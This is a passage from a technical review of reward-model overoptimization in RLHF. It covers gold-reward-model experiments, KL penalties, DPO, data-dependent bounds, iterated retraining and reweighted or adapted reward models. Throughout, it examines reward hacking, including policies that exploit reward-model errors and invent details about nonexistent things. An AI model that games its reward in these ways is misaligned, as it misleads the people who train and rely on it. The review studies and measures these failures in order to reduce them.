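*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm makes small changes to the policy and measures the reward each version earns in the environment that results from deploying it. The guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly to policy changes and the regularization to be strong relative to that response. In iterated RLHF, each measurement would require collecting new labels and retraining the reward model, which would be expensive.

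Stable policies are easier to find, but the known conditions are strict. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimization converges if there is a strong enough quadratic penalty on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If only the rewards respond to the policy, with sensitivity ε_r, the required strength is 24 · S^(3/2) · ε_r / (1 − discount factor)⁴, where S is the number of situations and the discount factor is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. With a single situation and no future rewards, this is 24ε_r. With 100 situations and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 240 million times ε_r, and a penalty that strong would almost completely prevent the policy from pursuing reward.

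Using mixtures of policies removes some of these conditions. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that mixtures can reach local stability in any environment, however abruptly it responds. Local stability weights comparisons between actions by how often the current policies encounter each situation. Global stability, which allows comparison with any other policy, is not always achievable. In one of Mandal's examples, a mixture is perfectly stable locally, but every mixture misses global stability by at least a fixed amount.

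The obstacle is the change in transitions. If transitions vary within a limited range, mixtures come close to global stability however the rewards respond, but a gap proportional to that range remains. Mandal proves that no algorithm learning only from the deployed policies' own experience can avoid this gap. For a chatbot that gives single replies, retraining the reward model changes only the rewards, so the gap disappears. But it remains, even with a perfect reward model, for an agent whose users or tools adapt to it.

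## Experiments that measure true reward with a gold reward model

The transfer bounds and the theory of retraining both refer to the true reward. Plotting true reward against the strength of optimization would require people to rate thousands of responses from every stage of training. In most experiments, researchers replace these raters with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its score as the true reward.

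Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design, which has four steps:

1. The reference policy writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts.
2. The gold model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred.
3. The researchers train smaller reward models on these comparisons. Their scores are the learned reward.
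4. The researchers optimize the policy against one of the smaller models and track both scores as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

The smaller model learns only from which response won each comparison, as an ordinary reward model learns from human choices. In the original experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the smaller ones had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which were held back to measure each reward model's loss. The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that followed written instructions.

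### The two overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far the gold reward rose above that of the reference policy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since the KL divergence is d², best-of-N has lost its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, this happens at 7.4 times the peak value. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

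Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The downturn rules out the simplest account of reward-model error, in which the learned reward is the true reward R plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Under that account, optimization selects partly for noise, so each extra point of learned reward brings only Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(noise)) of a point of true reward. That fraction is constant and positive, so the true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, and the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The downturn also fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that errors depend on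 the true reward.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and more to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against learned reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Larger reward models and more data

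Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for all sizes and the coefficient b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so using a larger reward model mainly delayed the downturn.

Reward models of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693, when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took as many training steps as those four passes but lowered the loss to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

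Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between learned and gold reward.

Later experiments support the same conclusions about size and data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models that compare two stories as the reward models. A 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the results on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. Using a reward model larger than the policy still raised these ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, the five best checkpoints averaged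 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter reward model and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) put learned and gold reward on a common scale and measured what share of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. For best-of-64 sampling, that share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

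### What a KL penalty changes

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimization. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. It only stopped the policy from moving further, which they compare to ending training early. They caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

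A penalty that works like early stopping can still be useful if it stops the policy at the right point. With a moderate penalty (β = 0.005), Wang and colleagues found that the gold reward leveled off instead of falling. In one run, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the learned reward kept rising. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 for β = 0.01 and β = 0.05. Those are single runs, and the drop is small.

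A strong penalty can also limit how much the true reward improves. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β, and the highest gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest penalty. All their policies were apparently still on the rising part of the curve, where more optimization helps. The best β depends on where the curve peaks, which developers do not know if they cannot measure the true reward.

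### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against the ones in the dataset.

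The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When a small β let the policy move far, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about equally well, so these data support a rise and fall in win rate but do not determine the exact shape of the curve.

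Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the DPO loss doesn't determine a single policy. For each pair, the loss depends only on how much the policy has changed the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred response and the other one. If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability can go to any response outside the data. For example, suppose a dataset contains two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and one annotator prefers the first while another prefers the second. The loss is lowest whenever the two remain equally likely, whether they have a 50% chance each or 0.5% each with the other 99% on a response outside the data.

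This also explains how a test on fixed pairs can improve while the policy gets worse. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports such a case on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. As the KL divergence grew, DPO kept getting better at predicting the preferred response in held-out pairs, but its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then declined. In a comparison run with a separate reward model, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout. However, that run may have ended before its peak, and DPO had the higher win rate at low KL divergence.

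### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model. Imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which somebody chose without knowing the rewards. A policy may then use these comparisons in any way it likes, but it must stay within K nats of a reference policy that ignores rewards. Its average gain in true reward is at most

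σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice. The limit from K follows from the entropy inequality behind the earlier KL bound. The limit from M comes from counting:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt.
2. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
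3. The policy therefore cannot beat someone who knows the true reward of every suitable response in the data and picks the best. Call that person's gain Z, and set it to zero if every such response is below average.
4. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · gain) over those responses. Each term has mean exp(σ²t²/2), so E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(σ²t²/2).
5. Taking logarithms gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + σ²t/2, and the best choice of t turns this into σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

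Aouad and colleagues also show that a gain close to the bound is achievable. If annotators compare every pair among √(2M) responses, they obtain a full ranking of them. For large K and M, the resulting gain is about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound because log √M is half of log M. The rate is the same when annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

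Raising the KL budget above log(1 + 2pM) does not raise the limit on the gain, and this threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, M. With p = 0.01, the threshold is 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons, where the gain is at most 3.3σ, and 7.6 nats for 100,000, where it is at most 3.9σ. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats. In best-of-N, where the KL divergence is roughly log N − 1, ten times the data therefore justifies drawing about ten times as many responses. Doubling the 3.3σ limit would take about 80 billion comparisons.

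The theorem shows that a budget above this threshold is useless, but not that it is harmful, or that a budget within the threshold is safe. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the reward model gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average learned reward then equals the average true reward for any policy, so overoptimization never occurs. Neural reward models lack this property, and the evidence that they fail beyond some KL divergence is experimental. For them, log(1 + 2pM) is better read as an upper limit on a sensible budget, and the safe budget may be lower.

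### Testing the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They paired up 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to get 300,000 comparisons. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons. They evaluated on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any tested N up to 8,192. They did the same for exponential tilts, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 responses.

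They then fitted the height of the peak as a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for four of the ten settings:

| Setting | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
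| 4B, exact labels, tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy settings, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, and the pattern still held. The results clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range the two are almost linear functions of each other.

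An R² of 0.992 also makes the link between the theorem and the experiment look closer than it is. The theorem assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data. But the evaluation used new prompts with new responses, so taken literally the theorem would predict almost no gain. The reward models' gains came entirely from generalizing to similar responses, which the theory represents only through the number p. Nobody measured p, and the fit leaves both constants free. The fits also describe the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, which a developer needs to know to choose a budget. The gold scores were not quite normally distributed, and Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies and human preferences to future work.

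### Close to the training data, but still at risk

A KL budget uses distance from the reference policy as a measure of risk. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached different gold rewards at the same KL divergence, which is evidence against this measure. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) instead examines distance from the reward model's training data.

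They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of β, and then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true reward as the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly, so they did not need a gold model. For each DPO policy, they also measured how far its responses lay from the centre of the training data in a reward model's internal representation.

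| β in DPO | Distance from training data | Disagreement among reward models | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | – | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most conservative policy gave the responses closest to the training data, but the scores for those responses differed most between reward models. A developer who ranked the three policies' uncertainty by distance alone would have got the order wrong. This can happen because distance from the centre of the training data measures how typical a response is overall, and a reward model's scores can still be uncertain for one kind of typical response.

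The claim in the title, that conservative training leads to more reward hacking, has much weaker support. It rests on three values in increasing order, which would happen by chance one time in six. The later training also used a penalty that grew with β, so the effect of the first stage is hard to isolate. Sahoo and colleagues define damage by dividing the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the periods when the first ratio exceeds the second. In the run with the smallest β, the difference between the ratios reached minus three million, which suggests that the starting accuracy was zero or almost zero. The damage figures are therefore unreliable. The finding about distance and disagreement does not depend on them. However, it is based on three policies from one model family, and disagreement is only a sign of possible error.

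### Equal accuracy, opposite failures

Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence about what a test on fixed data can miss. They trained two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, on the same pool of comparisons, adjusting the amount of data until both correctly predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences. They then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each reward model with reinforcement learning.

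The test of what the policies had learned used factual questions and questions about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws and towns.

| Policy | Reward model | Learned gain without gold gain | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | – | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | before training | – | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% |
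| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% |

Policies trained against the Qwen reward model almost always made something up. Those trained against the Llama reward model mostly explained how to look the answer up, even when the question had an answer. The accuracy test could not distinguish the two reward models. Neither could the gold reward on its own, because for a given policy, the share of the gain in learned reward that the gold reward did not support was nearly the same under both.

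### The gold model's own errors

Write G for the gold score. The error of the learned reward then splits into two parts:

r − R = (r − G) + (G − R)

Gold-model experiments measure the first part and treat the second as zero. If both models overestimate the same responses, the shared error does not show up in the results. Suppose the gold model in the earlier three-answer example also gives the exploit a score of 6. At β = 1, both measured scores rise from 0.106 to 1.71. The experiment appears to succeed perfectly, even though the true reward falls from 0.099 to −0.084.

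A riddle from the experiments of Gao and colleagues shows that this second part can matter. The policy had to say what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about tornadoes with a higher learned reward and a gold score of −0.34, so the gold score revealed the learned reward's mistake. But best-of-30,000 chose a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

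The gold models in newer experiments are better, but they are still reward models, like the ones under test. Wang and colleagues average two gold models, one of which, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, favoured invented details in the audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a reward model, trained on human comparisons, that scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs where guessing would get 50%. The paper reports this as the highest score found on that benchmark.

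Researchers can check a gold model against other judges. The two gold models of Wang and colleagues agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 pairs, and two judges from an unrelated model family agreed with their average on about 86%. Such agreement makes errors specific to one model less likely, but it can't rule out errors that all the models share. The agreement may also weaken as the policy changes, for the same reasons that the learned reward becomes less reliable.

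Raychev and colleagues openly discuss this problem with their gold model, which learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out labels based on those votes. In seven of eight matched settings, it gave higher ratings to policies trained against reward models that answered directly than to policies trained against ones that reasoned first. But the gold model also answers directly and belongs to the same model family. When a larger judge compared the best outputs from both kinds of policy in two of those settings, it preferred the direct-answer side in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, when the policy's gold rating peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line, a repetition that human readers would probably penalize more than the gold model did.

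Replacing people with a gold model may also make the learning problem too easy. A neural network computes the gold score, so a smaller network of similar design may imitate it more closely than it could imitate human judgment. If so, real reward models are more misspecified than those in these experiments, and the gold score starts to fall later than true reward would in practice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want.

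### Curves from human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, measure the start of the curve with human ratings instead of a gold model. They use collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people rated. They treat the ratings of one person or a language model as the learned reward, and the average of the other people's ratings as the true reward. They then reweight the collection by the exponential tilt to see how the average human rating changes, so nobody has to rate new responses.

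For small KL divergences, they prove that the gain in true reward is approximately d · (a − b · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found the same form for best-of-N. The coefficient a equals √2 · Cov(R, r) / s_r, where R is the true reward, r is the learned reward, and s_r is the standard deviation of r. The coefficient b depends on the skewness of the learned reward and on how the true reward varies at its extremes. Both coefficients are calculated from ratings that exist before any optimization. Up to 0.10 nats, using both coefficients predicted the gains on held-out items better than using a alone.

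The formula predicts the peak well in the three-answer example. It gives a = 0.334 and b = 0.721, which put the peak at 0.054 nats with a gain of 0.039. The actual peak is at 0.056 nats, with a gain of 0.035. The formula fails further out, as Choi and colleagues warn it may. At β = 1, or 1.26 nats, it predicts a loss of 0.53, but the actual loss is 0.18. The forecast also requires the exploit to be among the rated answers. Without it, b is negative and the formula predicts a gain that keeps accelerating.

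The policy that Choi and colleagues trained with DPO gained about half as much as the ideal tilt would have at the same KL divergence, and they had to score it with a learned reward model. The direct human evidence therefore stops at 0.10 nats, a hundredth of the KL divergence that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-N and a gold model.

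## Experiments that retrain or reweight the reward model during optimization

In most gold-model experiments, the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. Developers can instead update the reward model during optimization by collecting new labels on the current policy's responses, reweighting the old labels to suit the current policy, or adapting the reward model to new, unlabelled responses. Researchers report better policies with all three methods, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from a more accurate reward model.

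### New labels in every round

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. They then trained the policy using PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

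They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Training data | The latest round, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward model | The latest one, the average score of all models so far, their lowest score, or one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The reference policy, the last policy, or an interpolation between the last policy and its own starting point |

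In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at those distances with all three kinds of training data, as long as the policy restarted from the reference policy. At 200 nats the coverage coefficient C is at least e^200, or about 10^87, so no transfer bound based on the reference policy's responses could have been useful for these policies.

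The runs that used only the latest data give the best evidence that fresh labels matter. Their reward models learned from comparisons for 1,000 instructions in the first round and 1,000 in the fourth, so more data can't explain the improvement. However, these runs had only four seeds.

Pooling all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as one round's data, and Gao and colleagues had found that more data reduces overoptimization even when it all comes from the reference policy. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy would have separated the effects of size and variety, but Wolf and colleagues did not do this.

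Combining reward models worked less well than pooling data. With the smaller models, no combination clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. The three-answer example suggests why averaging is weak. If the first reward model scores the exploit at 6 and the second correctly scores it at −1, the average is 2.5. At β = 0.5, a policy trained on the average gives the exploit 8.3% of the time, while one trained on the lower score gives it about once in 12,000 answers. Taking the lowest score is also problematic, because comparisons don't determine each model's zero point. With the 160-million-parameter models, both the average and the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

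Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores. At high KL divergence, the distributions moved apart again in every round, even when their averages were close.

Each reward model in this procedure learns from labels on the previous policy's responses, and the next policy then trains against it, so the labels are always one round behind the policy being trained. Nobody labels the final policy's responses for training, so certifying the reward model on them would take a fifth round of labelling.

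Production data also suggest that new labels mostly improve a reward model's accuracy on conversations like the ones labeled. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose developers kept adding new batches of preference data to the reward model's training set. Between the September and December 2024 versions, accuracy on the combined test data rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chats and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive ones. Each new batch mainly improved accuracy on that batch and did little for accuracy on earlier ones.

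### Where the next policy starts

Restarting from the reference policy was the most robust choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. Policies that started from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Interpolating between the last policy and its own starting point improved performance steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

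Correcting the reward model does not immediately repair a bad policy. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the first policy gives the exploit 99% of the time. If developers then correct every score and train again from the reference policy at the same β, the true reward reaches 0.451. If they instead continue from the first policy and measure the KL penalty from it, the exploit's share falls only to 78% and the true reward is −0.58.

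A second round of the same training would raise the true reward to 0.845, which is higher than a restart can reach at this β, so continuing has an advantage if the policy can recover. But this calculation assumes exact optimization. A real policy learns from the answers it samples, and one that almost always gives the exploit rarely samples anything better. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to this loss of variety.

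Gauthier and colleagues try to stop the policy from exploiting errors that the next retraining would correct. Their method, foresighted policy optimization, adds a correction to the learned reward. For numerical ratings, the simplified correction is proportional to

−(r − R) · ‖∇r‖²

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. It penalizes overestimated responses, most of all where retraining can easily change the score. Since R is unknown, a second version uses the change in the response's score between the last two reward models. If new labels have just lowered the exploit's score from 6 to 5, the score is probably still too high, so the policy gets a penalty in advance.

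They tested comparison-based versions of both corrections on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, with another language model supplying the labels. A separate judge then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that needs the true preferences won 63.2% of comparisons against standard iterated RLHF, and the version that estimates them won 54.6%. The first comparison is uneven because that version also used the labelling model to choose which responses to train on. The second comparison is fairer, but its result was much closer, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

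### Why the old fit is wrong for the new policy

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues ask what developers can do with the old ones. They start from the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from a policy π, written L_π(θ). Two parameter settings matter:

- θ° minimizes the loss on pairs from the reference policy.
- θ* minimizes the loss on pairs from the current policy.

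By definition, L_π(θ°) is at least L_π(θ*). Collecting more data from the reference policy only brings the fitted parameters closer to θ°, so if the reward model is misspecified, they are an inconsistent estimate of θ*.

The gap can be large. In the confidence example, where the reward model scores an answer as s times its confidence, fitting to the reference policy's answers gives s = 0.89. At β = 0.5, the resulting policy gives the exploit 12.3% of the time, and the best fit on that policy's answers is s = −0.01.

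### Importance weights

Ackermann and colleagues correct the fit by importance weighting. They multiply the loss on each old pair by

w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π_ref(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x)]

A pair that the current policy is more likely to produce therefore counts for more. The annotator's choice does not affect the weight, because people's preference between two responses does not depend on which policy wrote them. Developers can compute w without new labels or responses if they still have the reference policy and know that it wrote the data. The average weighted loss on the old distribution equals L_π(θ), so with unlimited data the weighted fit reaches θ*.

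With limited data, the estimate can vary widely. Suppose developers have 1,000 rated answers from the reference policy and want the best s for the policy that gives the exploit 12.3% of the time. The weight is now the ratio for a single answer, about 123 for the exploit and 3.5 for the good answer. If the sample has the expected 100 good answers and one exploit, the weighted fit is −0.01, the correct value. With two exploits, the fit is −0.15. The sample has no exploits 37% of the time, and the fit is then 1 whatever the weights are.

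Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on this sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's loss under the current policy exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

4W · ℛ + W · C_ℓ · √(2 · log(2/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of pairs, W is the largest weight, C_ℓ is the largest loss on any pair, and ℛ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class of reward models can fit random labels. The whole bound scales with W, so if the largest weight doubles, keeping the bound the same takes about four times as many pairs.

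The language-model experiments used 278,496 pairs. If score differences never exceed 6, the bound's second term is about 0.031 · W at 95% confidence. Giving every response the same score achieves a loss of 0.693, so the bound is uninformative once W exceeds about 22. In the original three-answer example, a pair of exploits has a weight of 342 even at β = 2, where optimization still helps.

The method also corrects only the reward model's fit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that training against the corrected model need not lead to the best policy. With unlimited data, reweighting gives the same reward model as new labels would, so training can still settle on the same poor stable models or oscillate in the same way.

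### Reweighting in stages

Reweighting after every policy update would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. They train a reward model on labelled pairs from the reference policy.
2. They train the policy against it on 100,000 generated responses.
3. They compute weights for the original pairs under the current policy and train a new reward model with them.
4. They continue training the policy, with the KL penalty measured from the current policy instead of the reference policy.
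5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 if they want further stages.

The method is called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). The experiments covered two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and was used to measure how often each policy's response beat the one in the dataset.

| Task and policy | Standard RL | DPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
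|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, and the others come from single runs. OCRM beat standard reinforcement learning in every row, by a wide margin on summaries and by three or four points on chatbot requests. The result also held when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model; the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. A longer run levelled off at 74.9% after five stages. Three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training.

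### How much the weights contributed

These gains are real, but the importance weights may have had little to do with them. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights to

[w / (0.9 + 0.1 · w)]^0.001

The part in brackets can't exceed 10, so no pair can have a weight above 10^0.001, or 1.002. A pair that has become e^100 times less likely still keeps 90% of its weight. The reward model was therefore trained on almost the original loss. Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent as roughly a geometric mean over the tokens of a 106-token response, but a geometric mean would use an exponent of about 0.009, nine times larger than 0.001.

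An ablation with one seed suggests the same thing. On summaries, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further. Weakening the KL penalty in standard PPO did not raise the win rate as much.

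Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. These results lack a comparison with a reward model retrained with equal weights. The retrained model would probably have somewhat different errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first reward model might lose its advantage under the second. Retraining could therefore help even without reweighting.

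The clearest evidence that the weights help comes from a small simulation with unflattened weights, where a response is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked responses less and less accurately as the policy changed, and reweighting restored its accuracy near the current policy. After three stages the policy was close to optimal, while standard training had stalled.

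OCRM continues from the last policy, which was the worst starting point in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The results probably differ because OCRM's earlier stages had not ruined the policy. Ackermann and colleagues mostly used β = 0.05 or 0.1 on summaries, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, although the reward scales may differ.

### Adapting to unlabelled responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, by Wu and Choudhury (2025), introduces DIAL, which needs neither new labels nor the policies' probabilities. It uses the old labelled responses together with unlabelled ones from the current policy. A critic network learns to distinguish the two groups using the reward model's internal representations, and its success gives an estimate of the earth mover's distance between the groups' representations. DIAL then trains the reward model to reduce this distance while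 still fitting the old labels. If this works, the representation of a good new response is close to those of good old ones, and the response gets a similar score.

Wu and Choudhury state a bound for a reward model whose score changes by at most K per unit of distance:

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) · W₁

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two groups and error is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong preference. Unlike the bounds based on C, this one can be small even when the old policy would never have written the new responses.

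However, the bound holds only if preferences carry over between responses with similar representations, an assumption that the theorem leaves out. Suppose every old pair has one response at position 0 and one at position 1, and people prefer the second. Every new pair has responses at 0.01 and 1.01, and people prefer the first. The distance between the old and new pairs is 0.01. A reward model that scores a response as 6 times its position has an error of 0.2% on the old pairs, so the bound on the new pairs is 3.2%, but the actual error is 99.8%. Exploits violate the same assumption, because the reward model represents them much like good responses even though they are bad.

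Wu and Choudhury recognize this danger in their discussion of shortcuts. In one task, the model has to find the odd item in a list. If the old examples have a vegetable among fruits and the new ones a fruit among vegetables, the model can align the two groups by matching fruits with vegetables and still learn the wrong rule, "not fruit". DIAL still raised average accuracy on new categories in this task from 32% to 56% (chance is 20%). When English preferences had to transfer to Korean, Thai and Chinese, it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. Neither test used new examples that had been optimized to fool the reward model.

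The RLHF experiment, a harder test, used XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was an 8-billion-parameter language model's judgment of whether the policy correctly complied or refused. Wu and Choudhury trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on 227 prompts for 20 passes, and after each pass they adapted the reward model to one new response per prompt. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. They plot these results as curves but don't report the size of the gain. The true reward had only two values, so the experiment provides little evidence about open-ended tasks, where a policy can find many kinds of exploit.

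### Reward models that label their own data

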